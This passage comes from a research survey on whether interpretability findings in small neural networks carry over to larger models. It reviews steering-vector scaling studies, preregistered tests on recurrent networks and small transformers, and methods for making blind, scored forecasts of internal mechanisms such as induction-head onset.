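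Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues also found an advantage for the smaller model in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026). They compared OLMo 2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four behaviors and four steering methods, using a combined score for the success, coherence and variety of the outputs. The smaller model was significantly better in 8 of the 16 combinations, and the larger model was in 2. Billa, by contrast, found that the number of steerable concepts in Pythia models rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 at 2.8 billion, then stayed at 9 at 6.9 billion.

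Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, explain how such trends can come from the method. They steered 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, toward concepts such as Paris. When they used the same strength in raw units for every model, the effect seemed to grow steadily from the 0.6-billion to the 14-billion Qwen3 model. But the length of the raw vector ranged from 12 to 27 percent of the activation's length, depending on the model.

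Wu and colleagues set the strength relative to the activation's length, and chose the layer and strength on separate concepts. Steering then worked at every size, and the trend was no longer significant. The estimated slope was 0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. Over the four and a half doublings in that series, the interval includes changes from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The effect was between 4.5 and 7.1 in four of the five largest models, so there could still be a sizeable trend.

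The same adjustment would be worth making in the other studies. Until someone makes it, a forecaster has little basis for expecting steering to get stronger or weaker with model size.

### What a stricter version would fix in advance

A researcher can't fit a map before the target model exists, but she can record in advance how she will fit it and everything else that determines whether the test passes.

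| Choice | Bello and colleagues | Vitenko | What to record in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text for fitting the map | Ten million tokens of general text, with chat added for chat models | Web text and both models' reasoning | A named set of texts without the tested behavior, and the fitting method |
| Layer | Searched in both models for refusal | Same relative depth as in the source | A depth rule |
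| Strength | A range of values | Tuned on each target | One value, as a fraction of activation length |
| Size of the effect | Compared afterwards with the target's own vector | Within five points of the source's | A range with an upper and a lower end |
| Side effects | Not part of the three tests | Accuracy, with a limit on the loss | Expected loss on hard tasks and change on unrelated prompts |

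The strength is the hardest of these to set in advance. Vitenko's tuned values were 1.00, 0.75, 0.75 and 1.50, which follow no obvious rule. Someone who had seen the first three would probably have predicted 0.75 or 1 for the largest model and might have missed the required saving. Too much strength also does damage. At a strength of 2, the largest model ran on until it hit the length limit in 39 percent of its answers. Tuning the strength on the target model makes the prediction much weaker, because it changes from "this strength will work" to "some strength will work".

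The forecast should include side effects because steering can appear to work while harming the model. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) tested 23 methods on two models and found that no activation-steering method gave a better trade-off between intended and unintended effects than prompting. Billa's measure of collateral damage, the change in the model's predictions on 50 unrelated prompts, takes little enough compute to include in any test.

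Using Vitenko's results, a researcher could now write such a forecast for a larger Qwen model, setting every number that decides the result before running the model. For example, she could predict that the mapped direction, applied at a strength of 1 and 70 percent of the way through the layers, will reduce token use by 25 to 35 percent on the same 400 questions and lower accuracy on the competition problems by 3 to 7 points. She could also predict that a random direction will not reduce token use.

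## Two preregistered tests on small networks

In at least two cases, researchers fixed a claim about a network's internals before the data that would test it existed. Both used networks far smaller than commercial language models. Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* (on the program of the machine-learning conference ICML 2026) tested a claim about a mechanism in a simple recurrent network, and the claim held up almost perfectly. The other researcher tested a rule about what small transformers store and reported in a 2026 forum post that it failed.

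### How a recurrent network can remember something indefinitely

A recurrent network reads a sequence one token at a time. It keeps a list of numbers, called its state, and updates the list with the same weights at every step. According to EPFL's *Recurrent networks*, a course page from a Swiss university, the design assumes that the same rule applies at every position. In the Elman type, which Bugaud studied, the state h changes by

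h(t+1) = tanh(W × h(t) + u(x)),

where W is a fixed matrix, u(x) is a list of numbers that belongs to the token x, and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1.

An input-invariant dimension is a number in the state that stays nearly the same whichever token comes next. Suppose the state is a single number and W is 4. The token "a" adds −0.5, "b" adds 0.5 and "c" adds 8. The network starts at −1. While it reads only "a" and "b", the sum inside tanh is about −4.5 or −3.5, so the state stays close to −1. The first "c" raises the sum to 4 and the state to 0.999. From then on the sum never falls below about 3.5, so no token can bring the state back down. If the network outputs "yes" whenever its state is above zero, its output will correctly show whether a "c" has appeared, however long the sequence is.

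This works because tanh is almost flat for large inputs. Bugaud, in *Which Regular Languages Admit Provably Correct RNN Implementations?*, approximates how much the choice of token can change one number in the state as

gap ≈ sech²(z) × |Δz|,

where z is the average sum inside tanh, Δz is the difference that the choice of token makes to that sum, and sech² is the slope of tanh. In the example, "a" and "b" differ by 1. The slope is 1 at z = 0 but only 0.0013 at z = 4, so after the first "c" the choice between "a" and "b" changes the state by about a thousandth.

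Bugaud also proves where such a mechanism cannot exist. It requires a region of states that no token can push the network out of, and the network's answer has to be right everywhere in that region. "Has a 'c' appeared?" allows such a region because a "yes" never turns back into a "no". "Is the number of 'c's even?" does not, because the next token can always change the answer. The proof makes the theory easier to refute, since it identifies cases where the mechanism must fail. The experiments matched the proof. A training recipe built around the mechanism succeeded in 350 of 350 cases on patterns that allow such a region. On the others it succeeded at most 7 percent of the time, although ordinary training succeeded 63 to 100 percent of the time.

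### The blind prediction on 300 networks

Bugaud's procedure is called Predict-Intervene-Validate. In the prediction stage, the researcher uses the mechanism to derive what Bugaud calls a certificate, a check that she can compute for any network. She registers the certificate before generating the test data. Bugaud does not name the predicted outcome in the abstract. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation*, a closely related paper on the same kind of network, uses a certificate computed from the weights alone to predict whether a network trained on short sequences will stay accurate on much longer ones.

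On 300 newly trained networks, the certificate reached an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the probability that the certificate gives a higher score to a randomly chosen network that shows the predicted outcome than to a randomly chosen one that does not. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect certificate would give 1.

A certificate also needs a cutoff, above which the researcher predicts the outcome. Bugaud registered the cutoff in advance and chose it to make false alarms rare. Of the networks the certificate flagged, 97.8 percent showed the outcome (precision). It flagged 92.0 percent of the networks that showed the outcome (recall). If 150 of the 300 networks had shown the outcome, the certificate would have flagged 138 of them and about three others by mistake.

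Precision depends on how common the outcome is. If 95 percent of the networks had shown it, a forecaster who flagged every network would have had 95 percent precision without knowing anything about the mechanism. AUROC doesn't have this weakness, so the 0.97 is more informative.

Bugaud also tested 15 candidate hypotheses against thresholds registered in advance and rejected 13. The full count matters as much as the two successes because it lets readers consider how easily a hypothesis could have passed by chance. If 15 worthless hypotheses each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, at least one would pass about 54 percent of the time. The rejections also show that the thresholds were strict enough to exclude some hypotheses.

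### The interventions and the transfer test

In the intervention stage, the researcher damages the proposed mechanism and checks whether the behavior breaks. Bugaud edited the networks' weights, and all 393 edits aimed at the mechanism broke the behavior. The procedure also calls for clamping (holding a number in the state at a fixed value) and dose-response analysis (checking whether larger changes have larger effects).

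A perfect score here is weak evidence without a control, because a large enough edit anywhere will break a network. Venkatesh's ablation of every head in a model's first layer had this problem. Bugaud reports that the edits were controlled for confounds, which makes the result meaningful.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity*, a 2026 conference paper, raises the further concern that researchers usually summarize such experiments with a single number, even when they watched the results come in or steered the test toward suspected failures. Readers then can't tell whether an effect is stable or a product of sampling and choices made along the way. Registering the thresholds first removes some of those choices.

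In the validation stage, the researcher freezes all settings and tests whether the claim holds outside the conditions in which she developed it. Vitenko, by contrast, tuned the steering strength on each larger model. Bugaud's claim transferred in 160 of 160 cases "at 12.5× scaling". If the cases are independent, 160 successes without a failure are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 1.9 percent. For the 393 edits the figure is 0.8 percent. Bugaud also offers guidelines for choosing sample sizes. By the same arithmetic, ruling out a failure rate above 5 percent takes at least 59 successes without a failure.

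Bugaud does not state in the abstract what grew 12.5-fold. It could be the length of the sequences, the size of the network or something else. Length is plausible, because *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports that networks trained on 15 tokens were still fully accurate at a million tokens, 66,667 times the training length. If the 12.5 also refers to length, the transfer test shows that a mechanism keeps working as its input gets longer, but it is not evidence about larger networks. If it refers to network size, the test is a small, preregistered example of mechanistic continuity. Until that is settled, the 160 successes can't count as evidence that a mechanism carries over from small networks to larger ones.

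### A rule about what transformers store

The forum study built on a well-known result about the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had trained a transformer on lists of moves and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations, although the model had never seen a board. The study proposed a rule for when other transformers would build such representations: a property of the input is present in the residual stream if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token.

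The "only if" makes the rule easier to refute, because it implies that properties the model doesn't need will be absent. A rule that predicted only which properties are present would be very hard to refute, since a large network has so many.

The author trained transformers with 0.27 to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of sequence: Othello games, music by Bach, routes through cities, aircraft flights, a puzzle from abstract algebra, paths through mazes and web server logs. To test whether a model stored a property, the author trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. Probes can do better than chance even on random networks, as the experiment with film reviews showed. The author therefore compared the probe's accuracy on the trained model with its accuracy on an untrained copy, and counted the property as present if the trained model's accuracy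 was more than 0.10 higher.

The study also averaged every result over five random seeds and tested the probe on whole mazes or website visits held out from training, so the probe could not succeed by remembering parts of them. It trained further models on shuffled versions of each data set. If a probe scores 85 percent on a model of the real data and 80 percent on a model of the shuffled data, it is mostly detecting which tokens occur, not how they are arranged.

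The author also tested five kinds of sequence without registering a prediction, and the results seemed to support the rule. The gap for the Othello board was 0.344. In the music, a note's position within its measure does not help to predict the next pitch, and its gap was 0.006. When the author transplanted activations between notes that fall on the same beat, the model's predictions changed less than after a random transplant. Other results were less convincing on inspection. For the city routes, the probe found the location easily, with a gap above 0.5, but most of the effect of transplanting activations (0.74 out of 0.94) was already present in the token embeddings, before any layer had run. The model may have learned which places occur together without computing a map.

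### The maze and the web logs

For the first registered test, the author chose mazes because the next step in a path clearly requires knowing the current cell and the goal. Once the path is under way, the starting cell is no longer needed. On May 27, 2026, the author committed a prediction to a public code repository that the gap for the starting cell would be at most 0.10 late in the path. The author then trained a six-layer model with 2 million parameters on 100,000 mazes of 8 by 8 cells. The probe named the starting cell correctly 20 percent of the time in the trained model and 5 percent of the time in the untrained one. The gap was 0.152, so the prediction failed.

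The author then weakened the rule by adding a second way for information to reach the residual stream, called carry-through. Attention heads copy information forward from particular places in the input, such as the beginning, whether or not it is useful later. Under the revised rule, anything in one distinctive place in the input should remain readable, but a property that the model would have to compute should still be absent if the model doesn't need it.

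Four days later, the author registered predictions for both halves of this idea before downloading a new data set, the July and August 1995 logs of a NASA web server. Each sequence was one visitor's session. The size class of the session's first request appears in one place, so the author predicted it would be present. The number of large responses so far has to be added up. For example, after small, large, small and large responses, the count is two, and no single token contains it. Since the count also isn't needed to predict the next token, the author predicted it would be absent.

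| Recorded | Property | Predicted gap | Measured gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 27, 2026 | Starting cell of the maze, late in the path | At most 0.10 | 0.152 | Failed |
| May 31, 2026 | Size class of the session's first request | At least 0.10 | 0.168 | Held |
| May 31, 2026 | Running count of large responses | At most 0.10 | 0.291, or 0.220 after a correction for position | Failed |

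The correction in the last row controls for position in the session. The count tends to rise as a session goes on, so a probe that can read only position could still guess the count fairly well. The author compared sessions at the same position, and separately removed the part of the activations that position explains. Both checks left the gap above 0.10. The author added them after seeing the data, which would normally weaken a result, but these checks favored the author's own prediction and it still failed.

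Carry-through correctly predicted only one result in advance, the success with the first request. The author also counts the maze's starting cell as a success, which makes two out of two. But the maze result is what suggested carry-through, so it can't also be a test of it.

### The author's doubts and some further ones

The author gives carry-through about a 40 percent chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it. The author also sees about a 40 percent chance that it only restates the known fact that the residual stream lets a model pass information forward. In that case, the one confirmed prediction would have tested only what was already known. By the author's count, the original rule failed all three of its advance tests. In one of them, the author expected the model to store distance in the maze, but the probe did not find it.

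The checks that the models had learned their task were weakest on the two registered data sets, the mazes and the web logs. For routes through London, the model's next step was valid 99.7 percent of the time, against 0.06 percent for a model trained on routes with shuffled steps. For the mazes and the web logs, the only measure was average prediction error. On the web logs, this error was about the same for real and shuffled data, so the order of the requests may have helped the model very little. Training still made the count easier to read than it was in an untrained copy, but it is harder to say what a model that had fully learned the logs would store.

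If a feature has to affect behavior, as Barez and colleagues require, then a successful probe is also not enough to show that a model stores one. The maze model might contain the starting cell and never use it. Someone could defend the rule by claiming that models use only what they need, but that would be a new claim, and testing it would require an intervention.

### What the dated record added

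Without a record, the maze result would have been easy to explain away. The author could have set the threshold at 0.20 instead of 0.10, argued that the model does need the starting cell because it is the current cell at the first step, or left out the mazes and reported only the other domains. Any of these choices might have seemed reasonable. The published rule would then have agreed with nearly all the evidence in the article, and nobody would have learned that it was wrong.

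In both failed predictions in the table, the author expected a property to be absent, but the probe found it. These small transformers therefore hold more readable information than they need to predict the next token. Continuity claims about absence could fail in the same way. For example, someone might claim that a larger model will have no representation of whether it is being tested, because smaller models had no use for one. A retrospective fit could have hidden this pattern by counting the unexpected properties as needed, but the preregistered record ruled that out.

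A commit's date normally comes from the author's own computer, and the 1995 logs had been public for many years, so readers have to trust that the author had not already looked at them. This matters much less for failures, since nobody has a reason to fake a failed prediction. An independent record of the order of events would be more useful for carry-through's single success and Bugaud's near-perfect results.

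Bugaud's design was better in other respects. Bugaud tested one claim on hundreds of networks, enough to estimate how often it holds, and reported interventions as well as measurements. The forum study tested each registered prediction on one kind of model with five random seeds, so it shows that the rule can fail but not how often. Its author ran activation transplants on every data set but gives only probe results for the mazes and the web logs. Bugaud's study would be more useful to other researchers if they could trace what happened to the claim after each failure, as they can in the forum study.

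### Neither test compares a small model with a large one

In Bugaud's blind test, the new networks were of the same simple kind as the earlier ones. The forum study moved from one type of data to another and did not compare a small and a large model trained on the same task. Marin's recorded forecasts of loss did span a 300-fold gap in compute, but they were forecasts of behavior rather than internals.

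The networks are also much smaller than large language models and differ from them in design. Bugaud verified certificates for networks with up to 70 numbers in the state, so W had at most 4,900 weights. The largest transformer in the forum study has 13 million parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest Pythia model that Trott studied and about 1/900 as many as the largest Pythia model. None of the seven data sets was ordinary text, and the author explicitly makes no claim about commercial models or natural language.

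Bugaud's mechanism may not carry over even to close relatives of the Elman network. *Combining Theory and Benchmarks for Length Generalisation* reports that the certificate worked for 1 of 20 GRUs and 0 of 20 LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what stays in memory. The certificate made false predictions only when the network's state was too small for the task, so a forecaster who had calibrated it on networks with large enough states would have trusted it too much on the smaller ones.

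In the same work, the researchers made one modest forecast beyond the range they had tested. Their training recipe had succeeded for tasks of size 3 to 10, and they predicted blind that it would also succeed at size 12. It succeeded in 20 of 20 networks, compared with 0 of 20 under ordinary training. But the harder task had the same form as the easier ones, and the forecast was about whether training would succeed, not which mechanism a larger network would find on its own.

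Bugaud's statistics depend on having many networks to test, which is hard to arrange for language models. A developer trains one model of a given size, so a forecast about it is right or wrong, and there is no precision or recall to report. Researchers can instead register many claims about the same model, as He and colleagues did with 223 claims about seven models, but claims about one model may succeed or fail together. The forum study would be easier to extend into a small continuity test. Its author could use the 2-million-parameter maze model to predict the gap for the starting cell in a 20-million-parameter one, then train the larger model to check.

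## How to design a prospective test for a larger model

Several studies have done part of what a test of mechanistic continuity requires. The table compares six cases.

| Case | Prediction | Time of the prediction | Jump in scale | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, Marin | Final loss of a 25-billion-parameter model | Before training | 300 times the compute | Straight-line extrapolation, 14 percent off | Within 0.2 percent |
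| Induction-head law, Aoyama and colleagues | Update at which the heads start to form | After measurement, with a check on held-out models | None beyond the fitted range | Average of the held-out group | R² of 0.77 to 0.93 |
| Name circuit in Pythia, Tigges and colleagues | The same algorithm at every size | After measurement | 18 times the parameters | None | Expected heads generally carry over half of each step's effect |
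| Steering vector, Vitenko | Token savings, fewer doubting paragraphs, small loss of accuracy | Pass marks before the test, but strength tuned on the target | 138 times the parameters | Random directions | All three larger models passed |
| Recurrent networks, Bugaud | Which networks show a certain outcome | Before the test data existed | None in the blind test | Random scoring, AUROC of 0.5 | AUROC of 0.97 |
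| Stored properties, a 2026 forum study | Presence or absence of three properties | Before the author trained the models | None | Untrained copy of the model | One of three held |

Only Marin made its forecast before a much larger model existed, but it forecast loss, which measures behavior. Vitenko changed the internals of much larger models, but needed activations from those models to fit the maps. The two small-network studies predicted internals in advance and had a baseline, but did not make predictions for a larger model. In all six cases, the same people made the prediction and took the measurement.

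In a full test, researchers would predict an internal property of a larger model before anyone trains it, give a range for the prediction, compare it with simple baselines, and have someone else make the measurement.

### Choosing a property and a way to measure it

The forecaster first names one property and the sense in which the models should match. "The larger model will have induction heads" is a claim in Trott's functional sense, that some head performs induction. "They will start to form between updates 40 and 300" adds a developmental claim, which can be false even if the functional claim is true, so each claim needs its own pass criterion.

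She then finalizes the measuring tool on source models of at least three sizes, because a tool can give different readings at different sizes even if the mechanism is the same. For example, Aoyama and colleagues tracked the best prefix-matching score of any head. Their smallest model has 16 heads, while Marin's 535-billion-parameter model has 48 layers of 48 heads, or 2,304, so its best score will be higher by chance alone. Running the tool on untrained copies of each size measures this effect.

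Retraining the same model with different random seeds shows how much the property varies by chance. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models in six settings, with three seeds each, the standard deviation of the onset was between 2 and 16 percent. The law's predictions differ from the averages for the same settings by up to 39 percent, so most of its error comes from the formula rather than the random starting weights.

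The forecaster can explore the source models as freely as she likes, as long as she stops before anyone measures the target. Dial describes doing this before the 535-billion run, by using the hardware heavily for a month and reading plots by hand to find problems that nobody was looking for. One was a numerical fault that appeared once in 10,000 steps in one run out of ten.

### Fitting the trend and recording the forecast

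The forecaster next fits a trend to how the property changes with model size. She records the form of the trend, because two rules can give the same values for every source model and different values for the target. She can test her method by holding out the largest source model and predicting its value from the others. With the four preparatory models for Marin's 535-billion run, for example, she could fit the trend on the three smallest and predict the largest. The error of that prediction is a better guide to the width of her interval than the error of the fit, but the target is about 19 times as large as the biggest of the four, so the interval should be wider than one based on that error alone.

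The record then needs a number, an interval, a pass mark and a failure condition. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion C1 — Falsifiability*, researchers should state a specific result, with a threshold, that would show the claim to be wrong. In its example, the claim is that one MLP in GPT-2 Small is a main cause of the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The claim fails if an intervention on that MLP does not beat a random-vector baseline by at least 0.10 in two of three seeds, on 200 held-out prompts. "The circuit is real unless ablation fails" is too loose, because researchers can always add components until the ablation works. If two measuring methods might disagree, the record should specify which one decides.

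Results between the pass mark and the failure condition are inconclusive, and the record should say what else counts as inconclusive. For example, the developer may have saved too few copies of the model during training to show when an event occurred, or the target model may be unable to do the task. Otherwise, a forecaster could later blame a failed prediction on the measurement.

### Four baselines

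A forecast can be right for uninteresting reasons, so the record should include what simpler rules predict.

- **Chance** is the result for a random pick of heads or directions in the target, or for an untrained copy of it.
- **Nothing changes** takes the value in the largest source model and applies it to the target.
- **Architecture alone** is what the target's design produces, whatever happens as the model grows.
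- **Simple extrapolation** is a straight line through the two largest source models, usually on logarithmic axes.

The 535-billion model shows why the architecture matters. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a query from the current token with a key from each earlier one. Dial lists short convolutions on the keys, which blend each token's key with those of a few neighbors. In the sequence A B, the key at B can therefore carry information about A even if the model has no previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues gave small models similar access to the preceding token, and induction heads formed even in one-layer models. Part of any success in forecasting induction in the 535-billion model could therefore come from its design, and a tiny model with the same convolutions would show how much.

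"Nothing changes with model size" can't serve as a baseline when it is also the continuity claim, as it is for the induction-head law, in which size has no effect. The rival prediction must then be that something changes. Trott's slope for previous-token heads, if read as an exponent, would make the heads form about five times earlier in a 535-billion-parameter model than in a 50-million-parameter one.

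### Freezing the code and handing over the measurement

Once the forecast is complete, the forecaster freezes the code, prompts and random seeds and deposits them with the forecast in a dated record that she cannot edit. Before depositing them, she should run the frozen code from start to finish on a source model. Otherwise she may have to repair it when she runs it on the target model, and a repair made after seeing the output would give her a chance to adjust the result.

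Someone other than the forecaster then chooses the target from a class of models defined in the record, such as dense transformers trained on English text with a context of at most 4,096 tokens. Otherwise the forecaster could pick a model whose training recipe resembles that of her source models. Ideally, the person who runs the measurement doesn't know the predicted number, because measurement always involves some judgment, such as whether to discard a damaged checkpoint.

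Both sides agree in advance to publish by a fixed date, whatever the outcome. They should report on every registered prediction, as Bugaud did, and also identify any that turned out to be untestable.

### Statistical tests for a predicted circuit

A prediction about a whole circuit needs several pass marks, since a set of components can be enough to produce a behavior and still contain many that do nothing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), turned three expectations about an ideal circuit into statistical tests:

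- **Equivalence.** The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, so each should outscore the other on about half the prompts. They allowed anything from 40 to 60 percent.
- **Independence.** After researchers disable the circuit, the scores of what remains should be unrelated to the whole model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Every connection in the circuit should matter. To judge this, they added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change. Removing a real connection should change the result more than that.

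Researchers applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from small transformers built to run a known program, and both passed all three tests. The induction circuit of a two-layer model passed independence and minimality. A circuit that completes argument names in Python documentation passed only minimality. The GPT-2 Small circuits for the name task and for completing years failed all three. Researchers could remove about 20 percent of the name circuit's connections, and about half of the year circuit's, with little loss.

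A forecaster should run the tests on the source models first, then predict that the larger model's name circuit will pass the tests that their circuits pass. It would be unfair to require the larger model's circuit to pass tests that GPT-2's circuit fails.

Shi and colleagues also offer two easier tests, which compare the circuit with random ones. In the sufficiency test, they drew 100 random circuits and counted how many reproduced the model's scores less well than the candidate. The candidate has to beat at least 96 of them to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it beats at least nine tenths of all such circuits. The name and year circuits did this even against random circuits with 90 percent as many connections as the whole model, and the other two did it against random circuits with 30 percent as many. In the partial necessity test, disabling the candidate has to do more damage than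 disabling a random circuit of the same size. All four circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the Python circuit failed when they could come from anywhere in the model.

These results depend on settings that belong in the record, including the size of the random circuits and how researchers disable components. When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from altered prompts, disabling the name circuit did more damage than disabling the entire model. This did not happen when they set the activations to zero.

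The number of prompts also matters, because a circuit passes the equivalence test when the data fail to show a difference, which is more likely with fewer prompts. With a tolerance of 40 to 60 percent, a circuit that outscores the model on 70 percent of prompts is not equivalent to it. It would still pass about 89 percent of the time on 20 prompts, but almost never on 1,000. Shi and colleagues did not study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference, so a forecaster would have to check this on the source models.

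### What one target model can show

Running a single target model on 10,000 prompts measures that model precisely, but it still tests the forecast on only one larger model. The forecast therefore has to be specific enough that a rival forecast would probably be wrong, for example by predicting both a depth and a date.

Registering more predictions about the same model adds less evidence than their number suggests. A rough formula for the number of independent predictions that n related ones are worth is

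n / (1 + (n − 1) × r),

where r is the average correlation between their outcomes. Twenty predictions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three. Different kinds of property, such as a date, a depth and the effect of an intervention, are likely to be less correlated than 20 versions of one measurement.

A pass mark gives only a yes or a no, while a score also rewards precision. For an interval from l to u and a measured value x, a standard score on a logarithmic scale is

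S = ln(u / l) + (2 / a) × (distance by which ln x lies outside the interval),

where a is the chance of a miss that the forecaster allows, so 2/a is 40 for a 95 percent interval. Lower scores are better. The table applies it to three forecasts of the update at which a circuit starts to form.

| 95 percent interval (updates) | Score if the onset is at update 100 | Score if the onset is at update 800 |
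|---|---|---|
| 40 to 300 | 2.0 | 41.2 |
| 450 to 1,800 | 61.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 to 10,000 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

The vague third forecast is never wrong here, but it loses to whichever of the others is right.

For yes-or-no predictions, the forecaster can state a probability and compute the Brier score, which is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. If she gives an event 90 percent, she scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, so her 90 percent forecasts beat that on average only if more than 70 percent of them come true.

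### Which predictions are riskiest

A risky prediction is one that would probably be false if the continuity claim were false. The table lists kinds of prediction from safest to riskiest, with an example of each for a large language model.

| Kind of prediction | Example | What makes it safe or risky |
|---|---|---|
| A component exists | Some head will attend to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one | All of the standard multi-layer models in the 2022 study had such heads, and a search over 2,304 heads finds lucky matches |
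| Where it sits | The strongest such head will lie between 30 and 50 percent of the way up the stack | A random head has a one in five chance |
| When it forms | Its score will start to climb between updates 40 and 300 | Rival rules give dates from update 18 to about 900 |
| How large an intervention's effect is | Ablating the five strongest heads will lower accuracy on repeated random text by 40 to 60 points | The size has to be right as well as the direction, and backup heads can hide the effect |
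| What is absent | No previous-token head will matter for induction | One counterexample is enough to refute it |
| How the model will do a task that no source model can do | Heads that look up list positions, not answer texts, will choose the letter in a multiple-choice test | There is no source circuit to extrapolate from |

The order is only a tendency. A prediction of the third kind is safe if its interval is wide enough to include every rival prediction. It is also easy to predict correctly that a model lacks some obscure property, although both absence predictions in the forum study failed.

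The riskiest kind of forecast has some chance of success. Researchers could have guessed part of Chinchilla's multiple-choice mechanism from the content-gatherer heads in GPT-2 Medium, but nobody did, because Merullo and colleagues published the GPT-2 work after the Chinchilla study. To make such a forecast, researchers would have to specify how the target model will combine parts that the source models already use for other tasks.

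### A worked example with Marin's 535-billion-parameter model

The induction-head law is the most suitable published formula to work through, because it uses only settings that the developer chooses before training. Marin's 535-billion-parameter model processed 46.1 million tokens per update, according to Dial, and started with a context of 4,096 tokens. Its batch size was therefore about 11,260. The law gives

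U = 574,000 / (11,260^0.37 × 4,096^0.62) ≈ 105 updates,

or about 4.8 billion tokens out of 18 trillion. Marin extended the context later in the run, well after this point. The exact coefficients, before rounding, give 110 updates, and the refit to the settings with three seeds gives 70.

The published standard errors imply that the law's prediction for a single model is typically off by a factor of about 1.5. Uncertainty in the exponents adds further error, which grows with distance from the fitted models. Together they give a 95 percent interval of roughly 40 to 300 updates, or 2 to 14 billion tokens. This interval assumes that the law still holds at 22 times the largest number of tokens per update in the fitted data.

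There are good reasons to doubt that. The onset may stop moving once batches are large enough, as Aoyama and colleagues suspect. The law also has no term for the learning rate, which Marin raised gradually over the first 1 percent of the run, or about 3,900 updates. At update 105, the learning rate would have been less than 3 percent of its peak. The GPT-2 models used to derive the law, by contrast, had reached the full rate before their heads formed.

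A crude correction is to assume that progress depends on the sum of the learning rates. If the learning rate rises linearly over W updates, the first n of them add up to the equivalent of n²/(2W) updates at the full rate. Setting this equal to 105, with W = 3,900, gives n ≈ 900. The same correction moves the law's figure for the 2022 models from 0.37 to about 1.05 billion tokens, inside the range of 1 to 3 billion that Olsson and colleagues observed. This is only one match, and it was found after the fact, but it makes the correction a serious alternative to the uncorrected law.

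| Rule | Predicted onset (updates) | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of tokens as Pythia | 18 | 0.8 billion |
| The law | 105 | 4.8 billion |
| Onset stops moving once batches are large | 390 to 810 | 18 to 37 billion |
| The law, corrected for the learning rate | 900 | 42 billion |

The rival predictions all lie outside the law's interval, so the result would distinguish the law from them. The registration could read as follows. The measurer dates the onset with the law's method, a three-line fit to the best prefix-matching score in each saved copy. The law passes if the onset lies between updates 40 and 300. It fails if the onset lies outside that range or if no head's score has started to climb by update 2,000. The test is inconclusive if there are fewer than six saved copies between updates 20 and 1,000.

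A pass would mean that a formula fitted mostly to models with at most 350 million parameters can predict when an internal event occurs in a 535-billion-parameter model trained with a different optimizer and many times more tokens per update. It would also count against the idea that the onset stops moving. But the key convolutions probably make the heads form earlier, and the slow rise in the learning rate probably makes them form later. These effects could cancel, and a pass for that reason would not support the law.

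A late onset, near update 900, would show that the law needs a term for the learning rate. The law as published would have failed, and the corrected law would have to predict a new target correctly before it counted as a success. An onset before update 40 would suggest that the convolutions were responsible. If no induction heads formed at all, the result would cast doubt on more than the law, because either the claim that every standard model with at least two layers forms them would be wrong, or the measuring tool would not work on this design.

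The run is over, so no prediction about it can be prospective. A blind prediction is still possible if nobody has measured the heads. The forecaster would also have to say whether she had looked at the public loss curve, since Olsson and colleagues found that the formation of induction heads leaves a visible bump in the loss.

The saved checkpoints may not exist. Open Athena states that Marin provides training checkpoints, but the project has not usually kept very early ones. For its 8-billion-parameter model, Marin saved permanent checkpoints every 20,000 updates. In April 2026, *Make default checkpoint retention conservative* (Held, 2026) changed the default so that a run keeps only its final checkpoint, plus temporary ones for restarting after a failure. The team could have overridden this default for the 535-billion run.

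If the copies are unavailable, someone could repeat the start of the run. Hall notes that the architecture and data are on GitHub, and Open Athena publishes the code. A thousand updates would use 46 billion tokens, about 0.26 percent of the total, and take about five hours on the same 768 chips at the original pace.

A small model trained with the same settings as the large one would be a better source than the law. Training a 50-million-parameter model for 300 updates of 46.1 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOPs, close to Delphi's smallest budget. If the small model had the same key convolutions, optimizer and learning-rate schedule, the forecaster could predict that the large model will start to form induction heads at the same update as the small one. The main difference between source and target would then be size, the difference a continuity claim is about.

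Delphi's 25-billion-parameter model would be an easier first test of the law itself. It has an ordinary dense design and was trained with 8.4 million tokens per update, only four times the fitted range. The law predicts onset at about update 197, or 1.7 billion tokens. Marin has published intermediate checkpoints and several random seeds at three of the larger Delphi budgets. If the checkpoints start early enough, a forecaster would have several targets to predict.

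## Why such tests are rarely run

Nobody seems to have published even the easy check of the induction-head law on Delphi, and nobody has surveyed researchers about why such tests are rare. A few studies include a reason for leaving a model out. Most other explanations are inferred from what researchers can access, what it costs and what conferences reward.

### Access to the target model

The developers of the strongest models keep the weights private and sell access to the output. An outsider can ask such a model questions but can't measure its attention heads or steer its activations. Outsiders also tend to learn of a model after training, too late to predict its internals in advance, and they seldom learn the settings that a forecast needs, such as the batch size.

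A closed model can also change while its name stays the same, so Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, asks researchers to register the model's exact version and the date of access.

Closed weights can't fully explain why these tests are rare. They prevent outsiders from running mechanistic tests on closed models, but anyone can make a blind prediction about an open model, and such predictions are rare too.

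### Few suitable families of models

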